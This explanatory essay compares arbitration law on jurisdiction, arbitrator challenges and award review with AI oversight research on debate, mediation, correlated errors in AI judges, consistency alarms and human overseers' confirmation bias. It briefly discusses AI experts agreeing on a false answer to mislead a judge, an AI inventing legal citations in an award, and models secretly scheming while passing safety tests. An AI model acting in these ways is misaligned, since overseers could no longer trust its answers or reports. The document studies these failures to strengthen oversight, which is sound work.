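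The developer has to object to the arbitrator's jurisdiction no later than its statement of defense. Under competence-competence, the arbitrator rules on the objection first, but a court can still overrule it. The arbitrator can rule right away or wait until the final decision, called the award. If it rules right away that it has jurisdiction, the developer has 30 days to ask a court to decide, and nobody can appeal the court's decision.

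Meanwhile, the arbitrator may carry on and even issue an award. If the rest of the arbitration costs $200,000 and courts uphold one objection in ten, carrying on wastes an average of $20,000 per case. Waiting for the court would avoid that waste, but it would delay all ten cases and give any party that wants delay a reason to object.

The amended text in UNCITRAL (2008) also discourages parties from saving objections for later. Under Article 4, a party who knows that the other side or the tribunal has broken a procedural requirement, and who continues without objecting promptly, generally loses the right to object. The developer therefore can't notice a defect and wait to see who wins before complaining.

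### Objecting to the arbitrator

Suppose the developer accepts the clause but learns that the arbitrator used to work for the evaluator. Article 12 of the Model Law requires arbitrators to disclose anything likely to raise justifiable doubts about their impartiality or independence. A party can challenge an arbitrator only over such doubts, or because the arbitrator lacks a qualification the parties agreed on. A party that helped choose the arbitrator can challenge them only for reasons it learned afterward.

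Unless the parties have agreed on a different procedure, Article 13 sets out these steps:

1. Within 15 days of learning about the old job, the developer sends the tribunal its reasons in writing.
2. The arbitrator can step down, or the evaluator can agree to a replacement. Otherwise, the tribunal rules on the challenge. If there is only one arbitrator, that means the person under challenge.
3. If the challenge fails, the developer has 30 days to take it to a court.
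4. The court's decision is final. Until it comes, the arbitrator can continue and issue an award.

The parties can't contract out of the court's review, because it would be hard to defend giving arbitrators the final say on their own impartiality. Having at most two rulings also keeps the total cost low. In the earlier model, where each ruling costs twice as much as the last, the total is at most three times the cost of the first.

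The test is also easier to apply than a test of accuracy. The developer only has to prove that the facts would give a reasonable person doubts, not that the arbitrator is biased or would decide wrongly. Two companies could write a similar rule for AI graders. Either side could object that a grader came from the other's laboratory or shared training data with the model under test, and the objection could be settled without measuring the grader's error rate.

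People can still disagree about what the facts mean. In a Canadian dispute between two coffee companies named Aroma, the arbitrator accepted a second case from one side's lawyers without telling the other side. An Ontario judge set the awards aside in 2023 because of the appearance of bias, but an appeals court reversed that decision in 2024. As Mondaq reported, an Ontario judge then let the awards stand despite finding a breach of procedural fairness.

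Parties rarely challenge arbitrators, and most challenges fail. When the London Court of International Arbitration published summaries of 32 challenge decisions from 2010 to 2017, it said that parties had challenged arbitrators in fewer than 2% of its cases and that about a fifth of the challenges had succeeded.

### Who decides who decides

The law firm Taft lists three separate issues that the US Supreme Court has recognized in arbitration cases: the merits of the dispute, whether the parties must arbitrate it, and who decides whether they must.

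The starting point is *First Options v. Kaplan* (1995), in which the Supreme Court held that a judge should decide afresh whether someone agreed to arbitrate a dispute, unless there is "clear and unmistakable" evidence that the parties left that question to the arbitrators. A securities firm wanted to collect a debt from the Kaplans, whose investment company had signed an agreement with an arbitration clause, though they had not signed it themselves. The Kaplans told the arbitrators that they weren't bound, and the arbitrators ruled against them. The Court held that appearing before the arbitrators to object was not clear and unmistakable evidence that the Kaplans had agreed to let them decide the question.

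Companies responded by writing delegation clauses, which state that the arbitrator will decide whether a dispute belongs in arbitration. Rent-A-Center had one in the arbitration agreement it required employees to sign. Antonio Jackson, a former employee, argued that the agreement was too unfair to enforce. In *Rent-A-Center v. Jackson* (2010), the Court ruled five to four that the arbitrator should decide that argument, because Jackson had challenged the agreement as a whole and not the delegation clause in particular. The Court was again applying separability, this time to one clause inside an arbitration agreement.

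Some lower courts had refused to send a dispute to an arbitrator when the argument for arbitrating it was "wholly groundless." The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that exception in *Henry Schein v. Archer & White* (2019), a case about a contract that exempted some lawsuits from arbitration. If a contract lets the arbitrator decide whether a dispute belongs in arbitration, a judge must leave that decision to the arbitrator, even if the answer seems obvious. A judge who first checked whether the argument was groundless would already be making that decision.

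The rule didn't end that case quickly. An appeals court reconsidered the case and found that the contract hadn't clearly delegated the question. The Supreme Court agreed to hear the case again, then dismissed it in January 2021. Archer & White had sued in 2012, so the two companies had spent more than eight years disputing who should decide whether they had to arbitrate.

In *Coinbase v. Suski* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court considered two contracts that conflicted over who decides whether a dispute belongs in arbitration. The user agreement of Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, gave that decision to an arbitrator. Some users later entered a sweepstakes for Dogecoin, a cryptocurrency. The sweepstakes rules sent all disputes about it to California courts. When the users sued over the sweepstakes, someone had to decide which contract governed, which the law firm Weil calls a "fourth-order"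 question. All nine justices agreed that a court must decide this, because a court can send people to arbitration only if they agreed to arbitrate.

| Question | Who decides it in the US | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Who is right about the dispute itself? | The arbitrator, if the parties agreed to arbitrate it | *Hall Street* limits later review |
| Did they agree to arbitrate this dispute? | A court, unless they clearly left it to the arbitrator | *First Options* |
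| Is the whole arbitration agreement enforceable? | The arbitrator, if a delegation clause covers this and nobody attacks that clause specifically | *Rent-A-Center* |
| What if the case for arbitration looks groundless? | Still the arbitrator, if the contract delegates the question | *Henry Schein* |
| Which of two conflicting contracts governs? | A court | *Coinbase* |

Coinbase warned that the decision would invite chaos by encouraging people to challenge delegation clauses. The Court replied that parties with only one contract would still be bound by its delegation clause unless they successfully challenged it. An AI company could face the same conflict between contracts if its testing agreement named an arbitrator and a later data-sharing agreement named a court.

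In principle, disputes about rules have no highest layer, because the rules of each dispute can themselves be disputed. Gerard Vreeswijk modeled this kind of argument in *Representation of Formal Dispute with a Standing Order* (2000). In his model, a party can interrupt a dispute with a point of order, an objection that a move breaks the rules. The two sides then argue about the rules one level up before returning to the original subject.

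The model is useful for representing such a dispute in software, but any real procedure also needs a stopping point. *Robert's Rules of Order*, the standard American manual for meetings, provides one. Members who disagree with the chair's ruling on a point of order can usually appeal to a vote of the meeting. If someone raises another point of order during that appeal, the chair rules on it and nobody can appeal. This prevents appeals within appeals without assuming that the chair is more reliable on the later point.

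### When a court starts from the beginning

Delegation has a weakness when someone denies having agreed to anything. *Dallah v. Pakistan*, which the UK Supreme Court decided in 2010, is the strongest argument for full court review. Dallah, a Saudi company, contracted to house Pakistani pilgrims in Mecca. The contract was with a trust that Pakistan's government had created, and the government itself hadn't signed. After the trust ceased to exist, Dallah began an arbitration in Paris against the government. The arbitrators found that the government was a party to the arbitration agreement and ordered it to pay about $20 million.

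When Dallah tried to collect in England, the Supreme Court decided for itself whether the tribunal had jurisdiction and refused to enforce the award. Lord Mance wrote that the tribunal's view of its authority over the government had "no legal or evidential value". The Court could consider the arbitrators' reasoning if it was persuasive, but it owed their conclusion no deference, because otherwise three people could gain power over someone who had never agreed to arbitration just by declaring that they had it.

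American judges might well have done the same, since the government's position was much like the Kaplans'. Both cases distinguish between two objections that sound alike. The developer in the opening example signed a contract and now says it is void, so the arbitrator at least has a clause to rely on, whereas Pakistan said it had never agreed to the arbitration at all.

Full review took a long time and didn't produce one answer. Dallah started the arbitration in 1998, the award came in 2006, and the English courts finished in 2010. In 2011 a Paris appeals court reviewed the same award and upheld it. The English and French courts both applied French law to decide whether Pakistan was a party, and they reached opposite conclusions. A more thorough check by a higher authority can therefore protect people who never consented, even when it doesn't show which answer is correct.

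### Why courts leave an arbitrator's mistakes alone

Once it is clear that an arbitrator had the power to decide, courts almost never ask whether the decision was right. Under the Federal Arbitration Act, a US court can throw out an award if there was corruption, evident partiality or serious misconduct, such as refusing to hear important evidence, or if the arbitrators exceeded their powers. An ordinary mistake about the facts or the law is not one of the Act's grounds for throwing out an award.

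Parties can't add it to the list, either. In *Hall Street v. Mattel* (2008), a landlord and the toy company Mattel were fighting over who should pay for pollution at a factory site. They agreed to arbitrate but let the court overturn any award based on a legal error. The Supreme Court held that the Act doesn't allow this. If parties could ask for a full appeal, the Court reasoned, arbitration could become just a first step before a longer lawsuit. (It left open whether parties could get broader review under state law.)

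This limit is surprising because it overrides the consent that supposedly justifies arbitration. Two companies that want a cheap first ruling and a careful second one can't agree to have a federal court give the second. They can, however, agree to appeal to another panel of arbitrators, and some arbitration organizations offer such appeals.

A Quebec court showed in April 2026 how strictly judges can separate an error in an arbitrator's decision from a flaw in the procedure. An adult housing provider and the association representing it had claimed about 1.2 million Canadian dollars from the public health authority. The arbitrator dismissed the claim because the claimants had missed a 90-day deadline. They asked the court to annul the award, arguing that the deadline was illegal and that the arbitrator had let an AI system write the decision. According to Gowling WLG's *Quebec court weighs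 in on AI use in arbitration*, the judge held that a legal error would not be grounds for annulment and that the deadline was valid anyway.

The judge still annulled the award. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) reports that AI had invented every legal source in it, and that the firm knew of no earlier annulment for AI-generated reasoning. The parties had chosen a person to decide, and that person had in effect handed the job to software without checking its work. Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* notes that the judge did not forbid arbitrators to use AI, and that invented citations on a minor point might not have mattered. The parties had 60 days to choose a new arbitrator, who may well reach the same result.

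Few challenges to arbitration awards succeed. In England, a party can challenge an award for serious irregularity, a procedural failing that causes substantial injustice. The Commercial Court reported in March 2018 that only one of 112 such applications from 2015 to 2017 had succeeded. This is little evidence of how often arbitrators are right, since the court wasn't looking for ordinary mistakes. But it means a losing party has little to gain from a challenge, which discourages weak ones much as an appeal fee would. Even so, lawyers told Law360 (*3 Int'l Arbitration Trends To Watch*, 2026) that AI was leading to more challenges.

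### An AI system that drafts the award

The American Arbitration Association, whose international division is the ICDR, has openly built AI into its arbitration process. In November 2025 it launched its AI Arbitrator for two-party construction disputes that can be decided from documents, without witnesses, and it later extended the system to commercial cases. According to Bloomberg Law's *American Arbitration Association Introduces AI Settlement Tool* (2025), developers trained the system on more than 1,500 construction awards and refined it with expert advice.

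The parties submit their arguments and evidence on a fixed schedule, finishing within 40 business days of filing unless there is an extension or a counterclaim. The AI system summarizes each side's claims, evidence and legal sources, and the parties can correct the summaries. It then analyzes the main issues and drafts an award. A human arbitrator, whom the system picks from the association's roster, can approve, edit or rewrite any part of the draft before signing it. The award is normally due within five business days of the deadline for the parties' comments.

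The American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026) give a party several ways to object:

- Before the case starts, it can refuse to take part. If the contract calls for arbitration by the association, the case then goes to a traditional arbitrator.
- Both parties can agree at the start that the award will be only advisory.
- A party can object to the human arbitrator for bias, lack of independence or lack of diligence. The rules say that the association will then remove that person and the AI system will appoint a replacement.
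- After the award, a party has ten business days to ask for corrections of typing, clerical or calculation errors.

The rules don't require a party to give evidence when it objects to the human arbitrator, and they don't limit how many objections it can make. That makes a dispute about bias very easy to settle, but a party that wanted delay could object to one arbitrator after another. The association could probably stop this, since it alone interprets the rules and can drop a case if a party breaks its standards of conduct.

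Parties have no similar way to object to the AI system. By choosing the process, both sides consent to the AI making a preliminary decision. A party can correct a summary that leaves out an invoice, but it never sees the AI's analysis of the main issues or the draft award, according to the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page. If the draft misreads the contract, only the human arbitrator can catch it. The arbitrator is responsible for finding and fixing such errors, according to the association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*.

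A losing party may suspect that the arbitrator signed the draft without reading it closely. The parties in Quebec could prove this because the citations were fake, but a better AI system would cite real cases. The losing party also can't compare the draft with the final award, and under the rules it has agreed not to call the arbitrator or the association's staff to testify. Courts can still annul an award on the usual grounds, but evidence that the human review was a formality would be very hard to get.

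It isn't known how well the review works in practice. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reported that the system had produced no awards by March 2026, partly because both sides have to agree to use it. The association advertises that cases finish 20% to 25% faster and cost at least 35% less. It published nearly the same figures in October 2025, before the launch, and attributed them to early testing.

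### Experts who settle the question themselves

Mediators, unlike arbitrators, help the two sides reach an agreement, and if they succeed, nobody has to rule. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapts mediation to AI oversight. Two AI experts give different answers to a question. In each of up to five rounds, they look for the crux, the premise or step that explains why they disagree. Each expert can then keep its answer or adopt the other's. A weaker AI judge reads the exchange and gives the final answer.

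The researchers tested this on 620 hard multiple-choice questions where exactly one expert started with the right answer. They used two pairs of experts, GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4 and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking. Newer models have since overtaken all four. The table shows the average accuracy of two weak judges and the accuracy of the better expert in each pair working alone.

| Method | GPT-4o and Claude | GLM and Kimi | Average |
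|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Separate advice from both experts | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Mediated disagreement | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| Better expert alone | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

Mediation clearly beat debate, but an overseer who knew which expert was better could have done slightly better by always believing that expert. To check whether mediation merely favored the stronger expert, Jiang and colleagues repeated the comparison on questions where each expert was right about half the time. Averaged over all their tests, mediation scored about 59% and debate about 42%. Choosing an expert by coin toss would have scored about 50%, so mediation did more than favor the stronger expert.

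The judge, however, checked very little. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, the experts agreed on 607 of the 619 questions they completed, and the judge accepted 605 of those agreements. It was right 63% of the time overall, so the experts agreed on a wrong answer more than a third of the time. Jiang and colleagues call this an agreement trap. It was worst for GPT-4o and Claude on Humanity's Last Exam, the hardest of the three tests, where judges were right about 38% of the time after mediation and 57% after reading separate advice. One expert started each of those discussions with the right answer but often gave it up.

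The protocol also assumes that both experts are trying to find the truth. If they wanted to mislead the judge, they could agree on a false answer and would almost certainly get it accepted. Debate at least gives one side a reason to object. With stronger judges, debate did about three points better than mediation, probably because those judges could learn from the conflict.

In legal mediation, the people who make a deal also bear its consequences. If a builder and a client settle on too low a price, the builder loses money. But two AI experts that agree on a wrong medical diagnosis lose nothing, and the patient had no part in the agreement.

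### When one party can't consent

An arbitrator's ruling can end an argument without proof that the arbitrator is usually right, because the parties accepted the arbitrator before they knew whom the ruling would favor. The loser can hardly complain later that the other side imposed the choice. A developer and an evaluator get the same benefit if they agree in advance on someone to rule on objections to a grader. They could also keep that agreement separate from the testing contract and require each party to raise an objection within 15 days of learning the grounds for it.

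Unlike a party to an arbitration, an AI system that loses a debate before a judge can't sign a contract, has no assets at stake, and can't take its business elsewhere. It may say that it accepts the judge's authority, but its developers could have trained it to say so about any judge. Its acceptance is therefore no reason to think that the procedure is fair or the judge competent.

In disputes with other companies, the developer's consent can replace the model's. If a model's developer has agreed to an arbitrator, the ruling binds the developer, which can withdraw or retrain the model. Within a single company, overseers can instead rely on control, by setting up the software to accept the model's code only if the checker approves it, whether or not the model accepts the verdict. Control doesn't make the checker more reliable, so overseers still have a reason to let the model object. Article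 13 offers a workable pattern for objections, with a short deadline for stating the reasons and one review by someone else.

Neither arrangement covers the people who will use the model or be affected by it. Like Pakistan's government in *Dallah*, they never agreed to the arbitrator, and a private contract between a developer and an evaluator can't take away their right to question the result. A legislature would have to name the decision-maker for them, as it does when it gives a court or regulator the power to rule.

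## Can a checker's error rate be known without the right answers?

A legislature can let a regulator make the final decision on whether an AI model is safe, but it can't make the regulator's tests accurate. Most other ways to limit disputes also require a rough estimate of how often a checker is wrong. Overseers need one to choose the fraction ε of errors they allow for, to set the size of a bond, or to decide whether another level of review is worthwhile. An error rate is easy to measure when somebody knows the right answers, as with faults that the overseer planted. But overseers mostly use checkers on questions whose answers they don't know, so the two sides can dispute the error rate too.

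### Reading accuracy from agreement

Checkers' verdicts hold some information about their accuracy even when nobody has an answer key. Suppose two AI graders answer the same yes-or-no questions and agree on 82% of them. Assume that they are equally accurate and that their mistakes are independent, so one grader's mistakes are no guide to the other's. If each is right with probability a, they agree whenever both are right or both are wrong:

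a² + (1 − a)² = 0.82

The solutions are 0.9 and 0.1. As long as the graders do better than chance, each must be right 90% of the time.

If there are three graders, they no longer have to be equally accurate. Suppose A and B agree on 74% of questions, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. If their mistakes are independent and each grader is as accurate when the right answer is yes as when it is no, the only accuracies above 50% that fit are 90% for A, 80% for B and 70% for C.

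In 1979, the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a general method for estimating error rates without the right answers, developed for doctors judging cases whose true diagnosis nobody knew. Each checker has a table showing how often it gives each verdict for each possible right answer. *AGORA* (2026) describes the method as finding the tables that make the observed verdicts most likely. A computer guesses the right answers from the verdicts, uses them to estimate each checker's table, uses the tables to improve its guesses, and repeats this until the estimates stop changing.

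*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) tries to do the same with current AI models. It takes the answer that most models in a panel give and uses the size of the majority as a measure of confidence, so the panel can decline to answer when the models are split. Its theory predicts that this works well only if the models' errors are largely uncorrelated.

AI judges often violate that condition. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) points out that they have overlapping training data, similar designs and reused prompts, which give them common ways of failing. Judges that make the same mistakes agree more often without being right more often. The correlation ρ between two judges' errors measures this. It is 0 if their errors are independent and 1 if they always fail together. Two judges that each err with probability e disagree with probability

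2e(1 − e)(1 − ρ)

The table shows what 82% agreement would mean at different correlations.

| Correlation between errors | Accuracy of each grader | Share of agreed answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 1% |
| 0.2 | 87% | 5% |
| 0.4 | 82% | 11% |
| 0.56 | 71% | 24% |
| 0.64 | 50% | 50% |

The graders in the last row are no more accurate than a coin toss, yet they agree exactly as often as the graders in the first row, so we can't tell from their verdicts alone which row applies.

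### How often AI judges fail together

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured the correlations between AI judges' errors on pairs of AI responses where the better one was already known. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies, were each right 91% to 93% of the time. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.56, and they made mistakes together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Two judges with 92% accuracy and that correlation would agree on about 94% of questions. Anyone who assumed their errors were independent would infer from that agreement that each judge was wrong about 3% of the time, when the real rate is 8%.

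A standard formula converts a panel of n judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) estimated how many independent judges nine models from seven families were worth. The models judged 1,000 items from each of three language tests, with questions such as whether one sentence follows from another. The majority view of 100 people served as the right answer. On the main test, the average correlation between judges was 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, adding more judges could not raise the figure above 2.6.

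The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge 71.8%. Kohli estimated that independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%, even allowing for some items being harder than others. When all nine judges agreed, they were still wrong about one time in eleven. Dawid and Skene's method and a vote weighted by accuracy closed at most 11% of the gap, even with access to the right answers. (Some of the shared mistakes may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences, since a majority of annotators defined what was right.)

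Judges can agree on a wrong answer even when they have several answers to choose from, though more options should make agreeing by chance less likely. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the vote couldn't show which one.

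Asking one model repeatedly helps even less. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tried this with a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on a deliberately tricky test. Its accuracy was 46.3% with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. That small gain is weak evidence, because voting isn't expected to help a judge that does no better than chance. The correlations for repeated votes are stronger evidence, ranging from 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and from 0.66 to 0.71 for the more accurate MiniMax models. Predictions that accounted for the correlation were typically within one percentage point of a jury's actual accuracy, while predictions that assumed independence were off by eight or nine.

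Choosing judges from different companies is an obvious remedy, but it has done little so far. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested 15 open-weight models on true and false claims, using simple classifiers that read each model's internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of classifier it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. If p₁ and p₂ are the two models' error rates on false claims, they both accept a false claim with probability

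p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

A partner that makes unusual mistakes therefore doesn't help much if it also makes more mistakes overall. Hossain and colleagues saw the same tradeoff. Adding five weaker models to six leading ones doubled the panel's effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8, but the vote of the three judges from different companies was still more accurate than the enlarged panel's (93.3% against 91.5%).

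### What disagreement can prove

Overseers can learn something from judges' verdicts without assuming that the judges are independent. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) proposes using logic to partly solve the problem of "infinite monitoring chains," in which every checker needs another checker.

Suppose the two graders disagree on 18 of 100 yes-or-no questions. One of them must be wrong each time they disagree, so they made at least 18 mistakes between them, and at least one of them got 91 or fewer questions right. If the overseer requires 95% accuracy, at least one grader has failed, whatever the right answers are. An alarm based on this reasoning has no false positives, provided the questions have right answers. It also doesn't require another judge, since anyone can check the arithmetic.

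A losing party can't use the alarm to show whose verdicts to discard, because either grader may have been right on all 100 questions and the other on 82. The alarm also sets only an upper limit on accuracy. If both graders were wrong on all 82 questions where they agreed, each could have been right on as few as nine. Two graders that always agree will never set off the alarm, even if they are always wrong.

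The method can also use just the total number of times each judge gave each verdict. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety*, looked at 25 comparisons of AI responses from the MT-Bench benchmark. The benchmark's creators preferred the first response 5 times, preferred the second 10 times and called 10 ties. GPT-4's totals, in the same order, were 4, 18 and 3. There are 351 ways to divide 25 right answers among the three verdicts, and a computer can work out each judge's highest possible accuracy for every one.

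The totals allow both judges to have been right at least two thirds of the time on all three kinds of comparison, although Corrada-Emmanuel reports a limit of 46%. For example, if the right answers were 6, 15 and 4, GPT-4 could have been right on 4, 15 and 3 of them and the creators on 5, 10 and 4. No other division of the right answers allows a higher minimum, so the alarm should go off only if the overseer demands more than about 67%. A judge's real accuracy can be far below this limit. GPT-4's accuracy on ties, measured against human experts, was about 14%.

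An alarm may also mean that the question has no right answer. Human experts agreed on only about 80% of MT-Bench comparisons. Logic can't rule out that two graders who disagreed about the list of lawful criteria for the prejudiced landlord both applied a reasonable standard.

Gorbett and colleagues extended the idea to catch some of the mistakes that judges share. They ask each model about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72." A model that accepts both contradicts itself, and if two models do this on the same pair, they have certainly made a mistake together. Suppose two models both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in six of those they both accept the true claim too. The six contradictions show that their shared error rate is at least 6%. The other four shared errors go undetected because the models accept only the false claim,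 which is as consistent as accepting only the true one.

In tests by Gorbett and colleagues, up to 37% of the claims that two models jointly accepted were false, and contradictions alone could prove that at least 11% were. A model that has learned to answer consistently will produce fewer contradictions, however many mistakes it makes. The researchers therefore also trained a detector to rank the agreed claims by how likely they were to be shared mistakes. It scored 0.82 on familiar kinds of claims but only about 0.65 on new ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

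### Consistent judges that miss what matters

Researchers often test AI judges by checking that irrelevant changes don't affect the verdict. This measures reliability, which *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) defines as freedom from random error. Validity means that the scores reflect what the researcher meant to measure, and systematic errors undermine it. A thermometer stuck at 20 degrees is perfectly reliable in this sense but not valid.

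*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured both properties for seven AI judges across four subject areas. The judges assessed whether scientific claims went further than their evidence. Some of the experiment's edits changed only the wording or layout, so the verdict should have stayed the same. Others made the claim too broad or too confident, for example by changing "in this basin" to "in all basins" or by deleting "may." Three people independently decided whether each edit made the claim go too far, so the experiment didn't depend on one AI model's opinion of another.

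The judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the harmless edits, but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that mattered. They reacted to 44.5% of edits that turned a limited claim into a sweeping one, but to only 21.0% of those that removed a hedge such as "may." The researchers had set the judges' cutoffs to keep them steady on harmless edits, and looser cutoffs would have caught more of the important edits but also caused more false reactions. Still, all seven judges were worse at noticing when a claim became too confident than when it became too broad. Members of a panel of these judges would therefore agree with one another while missing the same overconfident claims.

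Comparing a judge's scores with people's doesn't necessarily expose such a problem. Chen and colleagues found that programs using only surface features such as length could reproduce 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets. A judge could therefore match many of the labels by favoring longer or shorter answers. Researchers may also interpret the human labels inconsistently. Chehbouni and colleagues compared three papers that tested AI judges against the same human ratings of summaries. The original raters had instructions defining "fluency," but one paper used its own definition, another gave its AI judge none, and the third added a confusing reference to "disfluency."

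Stress tests can find specific weaknesses more directly. In *Judge Reliability Harness*, a paper from the research organization RAND, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) tested four AI judges on each of four benchmarks. They reformatted, paraphrased, lengthened or shortened responses, and reversed the meaning of some so that the right verdict changed. No judge was reliable on every benchmark. On two of the three benchmarks with tests of both formatting and wording, the judges handled formatting changes worse than wording changes.

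One of the benchmarks used records of AI agents at work. Claude Opus 4.5 gave the right verdict on 15 of 16 records that the researchers had edited to meet the grading criteria, but on only 11 of 16 edited to violate them. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the opposite tendency, getting 12 and 14 right. The other benchmarks used only ten original samples each, so these tests are better at revealing weaknesses than at estimating error rates. When Yang and colleagues swapped the order of two responses, MiniMax-M2.7, one of the better judges in their study, changed its verdict 14.7% of the time.

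### People as the final judges

Many oversight schemes rely on a person for the final judgment, and that person's error rate can be just as hard to establish. In an influential 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people who talked to an AI model answered hard questions better than either the people or the model alone. But a reanalysis of the transcripts in *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) suggests that, on one of the two tests, people answered the questions they already knew and otherwise trusted the model. On that test, which covered factual knowledge, they sent an average of 4.5 messages before a right answer and 5.6 before a wrong one, and they did best when they sent none.

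Trusting the model whenever you don't know the answer can look like good oversight. Suppose a person knows the answers to 30% of a set of two-choice questions and would guess the rest, so alone they would be right 65% of the time. A model is right 75% of the time on every kind of question. If the person accepts the model's answer whenever they don't know, the team is right 82.5% of the time, better than either alone. But the person catches none of the model's mistakes on the 70% of questions they can't answer, where an overseer would need help.

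In their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave 106 freelancers 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban (an invented language). Participants rated how likely each answer was to be correct, read GPT-4's answer, did about 20 minutes of online research without AI, and rated the answers again. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right. Half of them also got AI-written suggestions on what to research.

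Participants with suggestions were right 73% of the time and those without 74%, so the suggestions made no clear difference. Participants would have been right 75% of the time if they had always trusted GPT-4. After their research, they became more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though less so than when it was right. Some treated their failure to find contrary evidence as support for the answer. One wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided." These were laypeople using simple methods and a 2023 model, so experts might well do better.

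If a person sees the AI's answer first and tends to look for reasons to believe it, the person's agreement partly reflects the AI's verdict. An overseer who estimated accuracy from agreement and counted the two as independent checkers would overestimate the accuracy of both.

Debate gives the judge someone who looks for contrary evidence. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared debate with consultancy on nine tasks, using weaker AI models in place of human judges. Debate did better on every task, but the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time, which made consultancy easy to beat. Debate clearly improved on a judge answering alone only when the debaters could see an article that the judge couldn't. When the consultant could choose its side, judges were as easily convinced by a wrong answer as by a right one. *Confirmation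 bias* (2025), an extended version of Recchia and colleagues' paper, notes that in another 2024 experiment stronger consultants made judges less accurate.

More recent results with people are better. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debate raised people's accuracy on claims about COVID-19 from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy left it slightly lower, at 60.0%. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) collected 507 decisions from people across five experiments on unfamiliar science and technology. They chose participants so that about half began with a mistaken belief about the topic. A debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, and consultancy again didn't help. Debate corrected some mistaken beliefs, but judges still chose the wrong one of two statements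 42% of the time. A weighted vote among several people reached 65.3% accuracy. With AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% but appeared to lower Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 78.9%.

A judge's error rate therefore depends on the topic, what the judge already believes, whether the judge has seen the AI's answer, and how the AI presents its case. The researchers could measure the error rate only because they had the right answers, and a rate measured in one setting may be badly wrong for another.

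### Ten papers that share one assumption

Judges can make the same mistakes, and the pieces of evidence they look at can also share a flaw. Bowkis, Buhl, Irving and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argued in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (May 2026) that such shared flaws could defeat current oversight methods on the questions where those methods matter most.

Under one plan, AI agents would research whether the next AI model is safe to deploy and estimate how likely it is to be scheming, meaning secretly pursuing a goal of its own. Nobody can safely put a powerful model in a position to cause a catastrophe and see what it does, so researchers have to combine indirect evidence. There are no clear criteria for doing this well, and people's judgments about it may be systematically wrong.

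Suppose that before any research, a model is as likely to be scheming as not. Ten papers each report a test that a safe model always passes and a scheming model passes half the time. The model passes all ten. If the tests are independent, the chance that it is scheming falls to about 0.1%. But suppose all ten tests rest on one theory of how models behave. The theory has a 10% chance of being false, and if it is false, a scheming model would pass every test. The chance that the model is scheming is then about 9%, and more tests based on the same theory can't bring it below 9%.

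In a debate, the judge could examine any of the ten papers and correctly find nothing wrong with it, because the mistake would be in how the overseer combined them. Current protocols treat this step as straightforward. Debate, for instance, breaks a claim into parts that logically imply it. Bowkis and colleagues also point out that a group of papers can depend on one another in ways that comparing any two would not reveal. Some of the smaller questions will also be hard matters of judgment, such as how far the results of an experiment on a weaker model apply to a stronger one.

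A supporter of debate could reply that an opponent can attack the shared theory. A judge can check the claim "All ten papers rely on this theory", and the debate can then turn to whether the theory is true. The overseer also may not need to know the exact correlation. Gorbett and colleagues note that two checkers can't both accept a false claim more often than the better of them does alone. By the same reasoning, an overseer who suspects a hidden connection can treat ten favorable tests as no better than one. In the example, this would put the chance of scheming at about 35%, which is a safe estimate but probably too cautious for anyone ever to approve a model.

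The reply is convincing when someone notices the connection, but weaker when both debaters learned the theory from the same training data and neither questions it. The cautious estimate also requires knowing how often a single test fails, and the two sides dispute that rate on questions without clear criteria.

### A measurement that could settle it

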